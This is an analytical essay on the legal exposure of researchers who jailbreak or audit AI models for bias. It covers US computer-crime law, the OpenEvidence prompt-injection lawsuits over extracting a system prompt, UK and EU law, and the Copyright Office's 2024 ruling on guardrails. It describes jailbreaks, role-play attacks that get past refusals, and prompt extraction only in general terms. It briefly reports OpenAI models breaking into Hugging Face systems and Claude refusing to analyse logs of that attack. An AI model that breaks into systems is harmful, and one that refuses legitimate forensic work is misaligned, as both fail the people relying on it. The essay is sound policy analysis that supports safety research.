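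This testimony makes the effect plausible but does not show how large it is. Longpre and colleagues do not report how many people they spoke to or how many had dropped a study. They acknowledge that their sample is skewed because it consists of people who chose to do safety research and leaves out those who were deterred, which could make the problem look smaller than it is. The sample could also make the problem look larger, because Longpre and colleagues argue for protecting researchers from suspension, and people who had been suspended had more reason to join that effort than people who had never had trouble.

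Some of the paper's own evidence suggests that the deterrent is limited. Longpre and colleagues observe that OpenAI's enforcement was "often lax," although many researchers hesitated to test its models. They cite about twenty studies in which outsiders found flaws in released models, many by methods that the terms prohibited. They also report that independent testing concentrated on OpenAI's hosted models and Meta's downloadable ones, even though OpenAI can close a tester's account. Researchers chose OpenAI's models because they were capable, widely used and available through an API, and for many those advantages evidently outweighed the risk.

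Even when enforcement is lax, researchers still fear suspension if they cannot predict when a company will start enforcing its terms more strictly. A company may ignore a hundred jailbreak studies and then suspend the next researcher, whose other projects depend on the account. A tenured professor with several sources of funding might accept that risk, but a doctoral student whose thesis requires access to one model has more to lose. So does an independent researcher like Southen, who pays for the accounts himself.

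The evidence is firmer that restrictions move research to other models. Matt Brown, a security researcher whom VPNLab.io quotes from Koebler's report, is buying hardware to run models himself because the large companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model." GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, helped him discover that his propane tank's gas monitor accepted hidden Bluetooth commands. According to 凤凰网, after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with Claude. Claude often refused because its guardrails classified the logs as an attack, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines to reconstruct about 17,000 of the attackers' actions.

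The substitute worked for Brown and Hugging Face because they wanted a tool, and any sufficiently capable model would do. A bias researcher studying how a particular hosted product treats people cannot substitute another model.

Himelstein and colleagues studied bias by suppressing refusals inside open-weight models. Their method requires access to a model's internal workings, so they would have needed open-weight models even if every provider had welcomed jailbreaks, and their choice is not evidence of this retreat. Attributing such a choice to fear would require asking the researchers why they made it, and also asking those who gave up before choosing a model.

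## Whether breaking the terms is a computer crime

In the United States, an ordinary discrimination audit that breaks a service's terms is probably not a federal crime. The law on jailbreaking is less settled, because the leading cases concern people who looked up stored information or opened fictitious accounts, not people who used prompts to get a model to write something. Even if the research is not a crime, the provider can close the researcher's account or sue her for breach of contract.

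| Consequence | Who imposes it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the account | The provider, without going to court | At some providers a suspicion, or no reason at all |
| Paying for breach of contract | A civil court, if the provider sues | A binding agreement, a breach and, as a rule, a resulting loss |
| Liability for unauthorized access | A criminal court if a prosecutor brings charges, or a civil court if the provider sues | Access without permission, as computer-crime law defines it; a civil suit also requires a certain kind of harm |

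### What the American statute forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. It covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which includes the servers of every large AI provider. A first offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years in more serious cases, such as those committed for financial gain. The act also lets victims sue, usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

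A 1984 House report compared the offense to breaking and entering. Courts have since said that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers outsiders who have no right to use a computer and insiders who use their access to reach files that are closed to them.

Congress did not define authorization, however. If the owner's terms of service define it, anyone who breaks a term may be committing a crime, including a sociologist who registers under an invented name. If authorization instead depends on a barrier such as a password, she has only broken a contract.

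### Housing testers and fictitious job seekers

American law has long accepted testers who lie in offline discrimination audits. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that Sylvia Coleman, a black tester, could sue a Virginia landlord who told her there were no apartments available but told a white tester that there were. Coleman did not intend to rent and expected a false answer, but the Court held that the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing, whatever their reason for asking. The white tester had received the truth, so his role as a tester gave him no claim.

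*Havens* is of limited help to bias researchers. It settled whether a tester can sue a landlord, based on the wording of one statute, and left open whether a landlord can sue a tester. Coleman also hadn't accepted any terms of service before asking her question.

A court considered the online version of the problem in *Sandvig v. Barr*. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to find out whether hiring websites, including LinkedIn and Monster, rank candidates differently by race, sex or age. They planned to post fictitious jobs, create fictitious job-seeker profiles, and compare how the profiles ranked. Because the terms of such sites forbid false information, the researchers sued the government before starting. They argued that the CFAA would violate their freedom of speech if it made this research a crime.

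They would state in each profile and posting that the person or job was not real, to avoid wasting anyone's time. A conventional ranking algorithm might well ignore such a notice, but an auditor could not count on a hiring tool built on a language model to do the same, because the model would read the notice too.

The government replied that the researchers had no reason to fear prosecution. But the head of the Justice Department's computer-crime section testified that a prosecution on similar facts was not "impossible," although he did not expect one, and the department never formally ruled it out. The court let the case proceed on that basis.

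On March 27, 2020, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. Judge John Bates reasoned that terms of service are long, changeable and seldom read, so they give people poor warning of what could send them to prison. Treating violations as crimes would also make each webmaster "his own legislature." Courts prefer the narrower reading of a criminal statute that remains ambiguous, and here that reading meant Bates did not have to decide the free-speech question.

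Under his test, a user accesses a computer without authorization only by bypassing an "authentication gate," a barrier such as a password that checks whether the user has a right to enter. Although the people in their profiles did not exist, Wilson and Mislove would not be bypassing a gate, because they would log in with usernames and passwords they had created themselves and pay where a site charged.

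According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr*, the court had taken the opposite view in 2018, ruling that the statute did prohibit fictitious accounts on employment sites. The ACLU, which represented the researchers, warns that the later decision was "just one judge's opinion." Other courts need not follow it, and because Bates dismissed the case as moot, he issued no order barring prosecution.

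The decision also left open some situations that researchers could easily face. Wilson had once used a real business's information to get into CareerBuilder, but the researchers promised not to do this again, so the US District Court for the District of Columbia did not decide whether it was legal. The court also did not decide what happens after a website sends a researcher a letter telling her to stop. It noted that breaking the terms could still lead to civil liability under other laws.

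### Gates up or down

The Supreme Court took up the CFAA a year later, in a case unrelated to research. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* recounts that Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police officer, ran a license-plate search in his department's database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose.

The court ruled six to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that this did not violate the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that someone who may obtain information for one purpose does not commit the offense by obtaining it for another. The offense depends on whether the person entered a part of the computer that was closed to them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry," as quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research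 from the CFAA*. She also objected that if every breach of a computer-use policy were a crime, millions of otherwise law-abiding people would be criminals.

This reasoning favors auditors. If a corrupt police search is not unauthorized access, it is hard to see why a paying customer's search for bias would be. But Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the court did not explain how a person has to get around a gate to break the law. In a footnote, the court also declined to decide whether a contract or policy can close a gate, or only technology can. Judge Bates's conclusion that terms of service cannot close a gate is therefore consistent with *Van Buren* but does not follow from it.

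For a customer of an AI company, the greatest risk of liability under the CFAA probably comes after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states held that breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself for liability, but that a person can violate the act by using the site after the owner has explicitly revoked permission. If a provider closes the sociologist's account and tells her in writing not to return, and she opens another under a colleague's name to finish her study, she can no longer argue that she merely used an open service in a forbidden way, because she knew she had lost permission to use it.

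### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy covers a researcher who accesses a computer "solely" to look for, study or fix a security flaw in good faith, and who takes care not to harm anyone. She must also use what she learns primarily to make that class of devices or services, or their users, safer or more secure. Looking for flaws to extort money from a product's owner does not qualify.

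Bias research probably does not meet this definition. A model that scores black applicants lower has a serious fault, but no attacker needs to exploit it, and few people would call it a security vulnerability. The researcher must have been testing a security flaw. The word "safety" in the last condition could be cited for a broader reading, but that condition concerns only what she does with her findings. The department has not adopted Longpre and colleagues' wider definition, which includes bias. But in 2024 it supported a separate copyright exemption that would have covered AI bias research, which suggests that it did not think existing protections for security research were enough.

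Jailbreaking may fit the definition better, since a way around a model's safeguards can reasonably count as a vulnerability. But if the sociologist jailbreaks a model to count its stereotypes, her purpose is not "solely" to test the safeguard.

An ordinary auditor does not need this definition. The announcement says that some conduct is not in itself enough for federal charges, including "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites" and violating an access restriction in terms of service. These examples cover the *Sandvig* research almost exactly, and would presumably cover sending invented applicants to an employer's screening software. The policy reserves charges for people who had no authorization at all, or who knowingly accessed a part of the computer that was closed to them, such as other users' email.

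The federal policy offers weaker protection than a law would. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that legal experts still advised caution, because a defendant cannot rely on the policy in court and it does not prevent civil suits. Every state also has its own computer-crime law, and the federal policy does not bind state prosecutors.

The department has moved its 2022 announcement of the policy to its online archive, under a general warning that archived information may be outdated. Archiving the announcement does not repeal the policy. The policy is in section 9-48.000 of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022). The department can rewrite that section without Congress, so a researcher who means to rely on it in late 2026 should read the current text rather than the announcement.

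### Whether a prompt can be unauthorized access

Unlike a password prompt, which checks who is asking, a guardrail checks what the user is asking for and normally refuses everyone alike. Under Judge Bates's test, a guardrail of this kind is not an authentication gate, so a customer who uses a jailbreak to evade it from her own account has not accessed the computer without authorization.

*Van Buren* leaves more room for argument, because a court could decide that any technical barrier counts. The court would then have to ask what the researcher obtained. Barrett's opinion describes forbidden information as located in particular areas of a computer, such as files, folders or databases. When the sociologist's role play gets a model to score an applicant six out of ten, the model generates the score in response to her request rather than retrieving it from a restricted area. On this reading,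 a jailbreak that yields only newly written text fits the offense poorly.

Other adversarial prompts are closer to unauthorized access. A system prompt is stored text that the operator may have tried to keep secret, so a researcher who extracts one to see what it says about race is at greater risk. The risk is higher still if an injected instruction makes an assistant hand over another customer's messages. That resembles the Justice Department's own example of unauthorized access, and using plain English instead of a stolen password would do little to help the intruder.

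The CFAA also punishes people who knowingly send a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorization, even if they obtain nothing. A prompt is surely information, so someone who deliberately tricked an AI agent into deleting a company's files could be guilty. Auditors who ask only for scores do not cause such damage.

### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

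In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot for doctors, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and its co-founder Louis Mullie in federal court over alleged prompt injection. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Mullie registered with the identification number of a real medical professional in Florida and then sent dozens of prompts, several disguised as medical questions, to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt. The company claimed violations of the CFAA, trade-secret law and the copyright rule against circumventing digital locks, as well as unfair competition and breach of contract.

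Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) described the same events as one fifteen-minute chat that produced nothing. The chatbot had answered, in various forms, that the question was outside its scope. Mullie had registered under his real name and, as a licensed Canadian physician, had no American identification number. According to Pathway, an OpenEvidence engineer had also tried Pathway's product by posing as a physician.

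Pathway argued under the CFAA that OpenEvidence's website had no gate because it was open to the public. This is only partly convincing, because by OpenEvidence's account the public could ask a weaker system two questions a week, while verified health professionals had unlimited use of its best model. If Mullie used someone else's number to get the better version, he may have bypassed a real identity check, which is close to the question about borrowed business information that *Sandvig* left open. OpenEvidence's strongest claim of unauthorized access therefore seems to concern the registration more than the prompts.

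The access offense requires a person to obtain information, and Pathway's better argument was that it had obtained none. OpenEvidence described attempts in detail but alleged success only "on information and belief," a phrase lawyers use for things they suspect but cannot yet show. A bias researcher who gets the answers she wanted could not make this argument and would have to argue that she was entitled to them.

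Even OpenEvidence did not object to testing itself. In its complaint, it calls benchmarking, in which a company tests a rival's model to compare performance, a "widely accepted practice," like a soda maker buying and tasting a competitor's drink. It compares prompt injection to sneaking onto the premises to get the recipe. A discrimination audit measures a model's ordinary answers, so it is closer to benchmarking. A researcher who extracts hidden instructions about race is seeking part of what OpenEvidence likens to the recipe, though her purpose is very different from a competitor's.

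The court never decided who was right. Doximity, another medical technology company, bought Pathway, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October 2025. OpenEvidence could bring its claims again, and planned to pursue them in a similar suit it had already filed against Doximity. It settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, soon afterward, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

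That left the Doximity case as the most likely to provide an answer. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported on October 20 that those companies had settled too, so none of the three suits will produce a final judgment on whether a prompt can be unauthorized access. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a guide for lawyers, says the Pathway case raised key issues and left them unanswered.

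### What a contract claim would require

Breach of contract is the more natural claim against a researcher who has clearly broken the terms, because the provider does not have to show that she accessed anything forbidden. The requirements vary by state. In Massachusetts, where OpenEvidence sued, a company must prove that there was an agreement, each side gave something in return, the company was ready to do its part, the other side broke the agreement, and the company was harmed as a result.

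It is easy to prove an agreement when a customer had to accept the terms to open an account, but harder when a website merely announces that anyone who uses it agrees to its terms. Pathway Medical argued that OpenEvidence had merely announced its terms, because people could use the chatbot without registering, but Mullie had registered. The sociologist could hardly deny having a contract with a provider whose API she pays for. She would have a much better defense if she had only uploaded a fictitious résumé to an employer's website and never accepted the terms of the company whose model read it.

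Harm is the hardest part of a case against a bias researcher. She has paid for her requests, so the computing costs the provider nothing extra. The provider could claim the cost of investigating her account. OpenEvidence claimed that investigating and blocking Pathway's accounts cost it well over $5,000, and Pathway objected that no computer had slowed down or lost data. This dispute also matters under the CFAA, which counts the reasonable cost of responding to an offense as a loss, because the Supreme Court said in *Van Buren* that the act's definitions focus on technological harm. A provider that spent $6,000 on staff time after an audit might meet the $5,000 threshold if response costs are enough, but have no qualifying loss if the act requires technological harm.

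The provider's real injury would probably be embarrassment, and a court may refuse to award contract damages for that. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the site and reported on hate speech there. X said the center had broken the site's terms and that the reports had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in advertising. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, finding that X wanted to punish the center for what it had published. X appealed. Under the judge's reasoning, a provider could not recover damages from the sociologist for customers who left after reading her results.

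Breaking the terms can bring legal liability even if it does not violate the CFAA. The data company hiQ won important rulings that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the CFAA. A court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and in December 2022 hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. Because hiQ was profiting from the data, it was a more attractive target than a university researcher. But many courts will award a token sum for a breach that caused no measurable loss, and they can also order a defendant to stop. OpenEvidence asked for an order that any product derived from its secrets be handed over for destruction. A similar order against an audit's data could hurt a researcher more than paying damages.

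### Britain and the European Union

British law is less favorable to researchers. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to access a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorized. The attempt can be enough, so Pathway's argument that it had obtained nothing would not have been a defense. The act treats access as unauthorized when the person lacks consent to access "of the kind in question," and terms that expressly forbid jailbreaking are at least evidence that the provider did not consent to it. A British court would not necessarily convict someone for role-playing with a chatbot, since a defendant there could also argue that a newly written answer is not data held in a computer.

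The act has no defense for research in the public interest. Security professionals have campaigned for one for years, and in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a defense for people who find and report vulnerabilities within agreed safeguards. Researchers cannot rely on it until Parliament enacts it. Like the American charging policy, the proposal was designed for security flaws, so an auditor who finds unequal scores might not qualify.

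European Union law deals with terms of service more directly. A 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish unauthorized access when the offender infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Its preamble says that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability. This is close to the result in *Sandvig*, but it is as unclear whether a guardrail is a "security measure" as whether it is a gate.

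Portugal has gone further, adding an exemption for security research to its cybercrime law by a decree of December 2025. Researchers must look only for vulnerabilities they did not create, seek no profit beyond their normal pay, do no more than is necessary to find the flaw, and report it promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority. The decree bans some methods, including phishing and other forms of deception. A sociologist who jailbroke a model and reported how she did it might satisfy these conditions. If she sent false applications to a human recruiter, the ban on deception could exclude her. An audit that found only bias would have no vulnerability to report.

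## The attempt to exempt AI bias research from US copyright law

Getting around an AI system's safeguards might also break US copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits circumventing digital locks on copyrighted works, and AI systems run on software that copyright may protect. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned the U.S. Copyright Office for an exemption that would let researchers circumvent such locks to study bias in generative AI. The Office recommended against it in October 2024 because it found that Section 1201 probably does not prohibit the researchers' methods, and that the actual obstacle is the provider's contract, which the Office cannot change.

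### What Section 1201 prohibits

Section 1201 is about access rather than copying, so someone who breaks the encryption on a film disc can violate it without making a copy. The lock must be one that "effectively controls access to a work," meaning that in its ordinary operation, people must apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is a typical example. Circumventing a lock means avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it, or unscrambling or decrypting the work, without the owner's authority.

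Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the statute, including one for certain activities of nonprofit libraries. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones, and anyone may petition for them. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, collects evidence from supporters and opponents, consults the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), and recommends a decision to the Librarian. Supporters must show that the ban hinders lawful uses of a type of work, or probably will within the next three years.

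A temporary exemption lifts only the ban on circumventing access controls, which under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention* "shall not apply" to users of the exempted works. Researchers with an exemption could still be in breach of contract, and the provider could close their accounts. Section 1201 also prohibits supplying products and services for circumvention, and the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) explains that the Librarian of Congress has no authority to make exceptions to that ban. Researchers who are allowed to circumvent an access control may therefore not be allowed to give colleagues the tool they used.

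### From bias to "trustworthiness"

Weiss asked for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases," and to share the findings and techniques. He wanted the exemption to include measures against misuse but did not propose any wording. Others made most of the case for the exemption. Weiss did not file an opening comment or take part in the hearings, although he later endorsed what the organizations supporting him had written.

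Those organizations wanted a considerably broader exemption than he had requested. The Hacking Policy Council, OpenPolicy and HackerOne (a company that helps businesses receive reports of security flaws) argued that it should also cover research into other harmful output, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The council and OpenPolicy also wanted it to cover AI systems that do not generate content. The council first called all this "alignment" research, but adopted the term "trustworthiness" after a group of academics, several of whom co-wrote the safe-harbor paper by Longpre and colleagues, said it was broader and more common.

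Supporters of the proposed exemption doubted that the existing one for good-faith security research would protect someone who manipulated a model into discriminating by race or sex. Such discrimination may not count as a security flaw. The Justice Department's policy on computer-crime charges leaves the same gap.

The opponents came from the app, film-disc and creative industries, and no AI developer objected in its own name. ACT | The App Association complained that supporters had not defined the research clearly and that the exemption could damage "all software markets." The organizations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs pointed out that manufacturers were building AI into disc players and televisions, so an exemption for anything containing AI might let people unlock those devices too.

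Joint Creators II, a group representing copyright owners, argued that supporters had not identified any lock or shown that bias research required breaking one. It also considered the request premature because lawmakers were still working on rules for AI. Its best argument was that an exemption would not help any researchers who were abandoning projects for fear of violating a service's terms. Its representative told the hearing that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability."

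The Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote to the Office in April 2024, and Senator Mark Warner wrote in May. The Register said both letters stressed the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI systems. She agreed that this research was valuable, so the letters did little to settle whether copyright law was preventing it.

In September 2024, the NTIA supported an exemption in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), but noted that several of the barriers supporters had listed did not appear to fall under Section 1201. It asked the Copyright Office to grant the exemption if it found that researchers were circumventing actual access controls, and to say so explicitly if it found that they were not, because the uncertainty itself burdened important research.

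The NTIA also remarked that neither side in these proceedings has much incentive to examine whether a lock exists. Opponents did raise the issue here, but the remark fits the supporters, who could win an exemption only by arguing that their own methods were otherwise illegal. If the Office had accepted that argument and still refused the exemption, the supporters would have been worse off than before they applied.

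### How the Register narrowed the request

Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, accepted the wider purpose and was willing to treat trustworthiness research as one category, because the studies in the record used much the same techniques for every kind of unwanted output. Widening the petition beyond bias therefore gave opponents something to object to, but it did not cause the petition to fail.

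Perlmutter did not accept the wider range of technology. Supporters had given no examples of research on AI built into phones or televisions, or of Section 1201 obstructing work on a downloadable model. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, their concerns were specific to systems that a provider runs on its own servers. She limited her analysis to those systems, which removed the disc industry's main worry.

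This created a problem for the supporters' proposed wording, which covered people testing a device they had lawfully acquired, or a system whose owner or operator had authorized the test. But customers do not acquire a hosted chatbot, and the researchers complained that operators refused the permission that would have made an exemption unnecessary.

The NTIA proposed dropping both conditions. Perlmutter did not have to decide on that proposal, but she called it a "dramatic expansion" over earlier exemptions, which concerned works and devices that people had lawfully obtained. She had significant reservations about letting people circumvent controls on servers they had no legal right to use. She mentioned the risk of abuse and the cost of large volumes of AI computing, which might make it harder for providers to offer free or cheap services. The cost argument is reasonable for free accounts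 but weak in the sociologist's case, because she pays for each of her 2,000 requests.

Perlmutter saw no great problem with copying. She thought copyright probably protects some of the programs around a model, such as filters and the user interface. It was less clear whether copyright protects the model itself, or whether customers ever gain access to the model in the legal sense, since other programs may relay messages between the customer and the model.

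She concluded that even if researchers did copy something protected, all four fair use factors would favor them. Supporters had argued that research on bias has a different purpose from the software it examines, that the software is functional rather than artistic, that researchers need to reproduce very little of it, and that their findings do not replace the product.

### Logins, rate limits and guardrails

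The petition failed on causation. Supporters had to show that, without Section 1201, researchers could lawfully have gained the access they needed. Perlmutter reviewed the barriers they had named and found that, as the record described them, none was a digital lock that researchers were circumventing.

A login page is an access control, and a researcher who hacked past one could violate Section 1201. But supporters had described people who logged in with valid credentials and then broke the terms, or who opened new accounts after a ban. Most federal trial courts that have considered the question do not regard this as circumvention. In 2004, a court in New York found no circumvention where the defendant had entered a password that the plaintiff had issued. Another court held in 2012 that using deception to gain access is not the kind of circumvention Congress meant to prevent. By that reasoning,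 the sociologist would not violate Section 1201 by registering under an invented name.

Perlmutter added that finding this conduct outside the prohibition did not mean she approved of it. A researcher whose account the provider has closed probably does not violate Section 1201 by opening another to continue her study, but after an explicit written ban, doing so is the step most likely to get her into trouble under the law on unauthorized access.

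Rate limits were an easier case because they require people to refrain from sending too many requests, whereas a lock requires them to supply something, such as a password. The Hacking Policy Council had listed automatic delays among the ways around these limits. A program that uses this technique waits after an error message before trying again, and waits longer after each further error. Perlmutter found that OpenAI's documentation recommended the technique and supplied code for it, so using it looked more like obeying the limit than evading it.

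The council had also mentioned switching between internet addresses. In 2016, a federal court in Indiana rejected a Section 1201 claim against companies that got around a block on traffic from certain cloud services and internet providers, because they could still reach the website through other providers and the block therefore did not effectively control access. Perlmutter relied on this case but acknowledged that the record on the point was thin. The NTIA reached the same conclusion about rate limits more simply, reasoning that a limit takes effect only after the user has gained access to the software.

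Perlmutter found that guardrails, which mattered most to the researchers, do not control access to a work, because users need no key or special process to get past them. An almost endless variety of ordinary prompts passes the filters and produces an answer. The disc-encryption organizations had similarly argued that getting past a guardrail gives the user no additional access to the underlying copyrighted work. When the sociologist uses role play to get a score that the model had refused to give, she is using the same software as before.

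Perlmutter also doubted that a jailbreak prompt would count as circumvention even if guardrails were locks. Such a prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but nothing in the record indicated that it disables the safeguard or that the system treats it differently from any other prompt. Any consequences for the user therefore come from the provider's terms. She distinguished this from the older sense of "jailbreaking" a phone, which means getting into its operating system to install or remove software.

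This is the weaker half of her reasoning. An SQL injection also arrives through an ordinary form, yet few people would deny that the attacker had bypassed something. Perlmutter thought that one kind of jailbreak, which adds seemingly random text to a request, came closer to traditional circumvention, although she doubted that it impaired a model's training any more than clever wording does. Her argument that a guardrail does not control access to a copyrighted work is stronger because it does not depend on how the jailbreak works.

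Perlmutter dealt with fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a customer's own examples, in much the same way. Academics had cited a study showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, even by accident when the customer's purpose is innocent. She took this as evidence that safety training is not an effective lock.

The NTIA argued that a researcher who used a jailbreak to extract a system prompt would be circumventing a digital lock if the model had been trained not to reveal the prompt. Perlmutter disagreed, replying only that jailbreaking, as the record described it, was unlikely to involve circumvention.

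Her reply does not fully answer the NTIA. A system prompt is existing text that the operator may want to keep secret, so it resembles a locked work much more closely than a newly written score does. The statute's definition is still a problem for the NTIA, because it describes a lock that people can open with the owner's authority, and a model that does not show its instructions to any user may not allow this. A bias researcher who wants to know what an operator has told its model about race therefore has less reason to rely on Perlmutter's finding than one who only wants the model to answer a question.

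### The evidence of harm

Perlmutter also found little evidence that Section 1201 had harmed anyone's research. Supporters relied on a jailbreak study whose authors left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main tests because Ernie suspended accounts after repeated attempts. She accepted this as some evidence that account controls hinder research, but the authors never said they would have evaded the suspensions if Section 1201 had allowed it.

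The Midjourney case had a similar weakness. After two bans, Reid Southen opened two more accounts and finished his project, and the record contained no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him under Section 1201. Perlmutter also objected that Longpre and colleagues cited no support for their estimate of the suspensions' cost and did not compare it with a typical research budget.

She was equally critical of the claim that fear of Section 1201 deters researchers. The safe-harbor paper did not name any project abandoned because of that fear. It instead cited an earlier exemption request by security researchers, OpenAI's accusation of hacking against *The New York Times* in a copyright lawsuit, and the petition for an exemption to study AI bias. Perlmutter answered that the security researchers did different work and had presented different evidence, and that OpenAI's accusation was not clearly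 about Section 1201. The bias petition was the one she was deciding, so it could not count as evidence for itself.

The record contained many studies of hosted systems that seemed to have gone ahead without difficulty. Researchers had tried adversarial prompts on ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Google's Bard, and even the researchers who had trouble with Ernie reported no incidents with the four other chatbots they tested. Published studies leave out researchers who were deterred, but supporters could have asked people who had given up a project to describe what stopped them. Perlmutter said that she did not necessarily need to see a threatened lawsuit, but that the lack of any concrete example was significant when the law probably did not apply.

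The NTIA gave more weight to academics' statements about their fears. It sensibly argued that a ban in the contract does not make Section 1201 harmless, since the penalty for breaking a contract may be lower. The statute would deter a researcher who was willing to lose an account but not to face a copyright suit, even if the contract already prohibited her test. But supporters had not produced such a researcher, and their own submissions weakened their case. The academics had written that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers," and the safe-harbor paper stated that "legal safe harbors still do not prevent account suspensions."

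### Why supporters called it a partial win

The Librarian accepted the recommendation, and the final rule appeared on October 28, 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, as saying the denial was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201."

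The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the outcome a partial win for AI red teaming. Researchers did not get the exemption, but the Office stated in writing that their usual methods probably do not violate Section 1201. The NTIA had asked for such a statement in case the Office refused the exemption. A researcher who receives a threatening letter citing Section 1201 can now quote the Office's statement in her reply.

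The denial may even have been better than an exemption in one respect. Perlmutter worried that exempting good-faith research would lead people to infer that the same conduct was illegal for everyone else. A journalist who jailbroke a chatbot for a story, or a customer who did it out of curiosity, might then have seemed to be breaking the law. Her finding does not have this side effect because it concerns the method, regardless of why someone uses it.

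It may also make publishing methods safer. Weiss had wanted researchers to be able to share their techniques, but the Librarian could not have exempted them from the ban on supplying circumvention tools. However, if a jailbreak prompt does not circumvent anything, a collection of such prompts should not count as a circumvention tool. Perlmutter did not decide this, and the assumption would be riskier for prompts that extract hidden instructions.

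An exemption would have suspended the prohibition for anyone who met its conditions. Perlmutter's finding gives researchers less certainty because it is part of the reasoning in a recommendation, not a court judgment, and she qualified nearly every step of it. She wrote that the research "does not appear" to fall under Section 1201, that it was "unlikely" to do so, and that she was judging only the evidence before her. Little of that evidence explained which programs a guardrail protects or whether researchers gain access to them. A judge with better technical evidence could reach a different conclusion, and the reference to what "most" trial courts have held about valid passwords implies that some have disagreed.

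Despite the finding, OpenEvidence included a claim about circumventing digital locks when it sued Pathway Medical over its system prompt four months after the denial. The situation was close to the one on which the NTIA and Perlmutter had disagreed, but the case ended without a ruling. Such a claim would presumably be harder to make against a sociologist who asks a chatbot to compare job applicants than against a competitor.

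Neither the finding nor the exemption would have prevented a suspension. If the sociologist used a role play to get past a refusal, her provider could accept Perlmutter's analysis and still close her account. Under that analysis, the matter depends on the terms of service, which forbid the role play.

Perlmutter also declined the NTIA's fallback proposal to interpret the existing exemption for security research as covering some research on AI trustworthiness. The agency had suggested that biased or discriminatory output might qualify as a "security flaw or vulnerability." She answered that nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and that the record might not have supported an expansion. The exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorization, so it would probably not have helped researchers who test hosted models without permission. She suggested that Congress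 might wish to act and invited researchers to return in the next proceeding if they could show that Section 1201 was affecting their work.

### The 2027 proceeding

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets out the timetable for that proceeding, which is now under way. The deadline for petitions was August 24, 2026, and on October 28 the Office published a notice that grouped the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027. Supporters may then reply until March 22. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

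The Copyright Office intends to renew all the current exemptions without a full review except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a full review because manufacturers and others objected. In *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an article for investors, Gayed (2026) reports that the Office plans to renew the exemption for good-faith security research and to keep the renewed exemptions in their current form. Renewal would therefore not extend the security exemption to bias research.

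Gayed describes six of the ten classes, which cover captioning, disc playback, smart television software that recognizes what people are watching, two matters related to video games, and repair. None of these would help someone who tests a chatbot for bias. He does not describe the other four, so it is unclear whether one of them revives the AI research proposal that the Office rejected in 2024.

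Elsewhere, the notice discusses AI in relation to an existing exemption that lets nonprofit academic researchers unlock films and books for text and data mining, meaning computer analysis of large collections. In response to a publishers' association, the Office confirmed that these researchers may circumvent locks to compile data for training AI models. A bias researcher at a university could use the exemption to build a model, or to study how a collection of books might affect a model trained on it. The exemption does not give her the right to test a commercial model in breach of the provider's terms.

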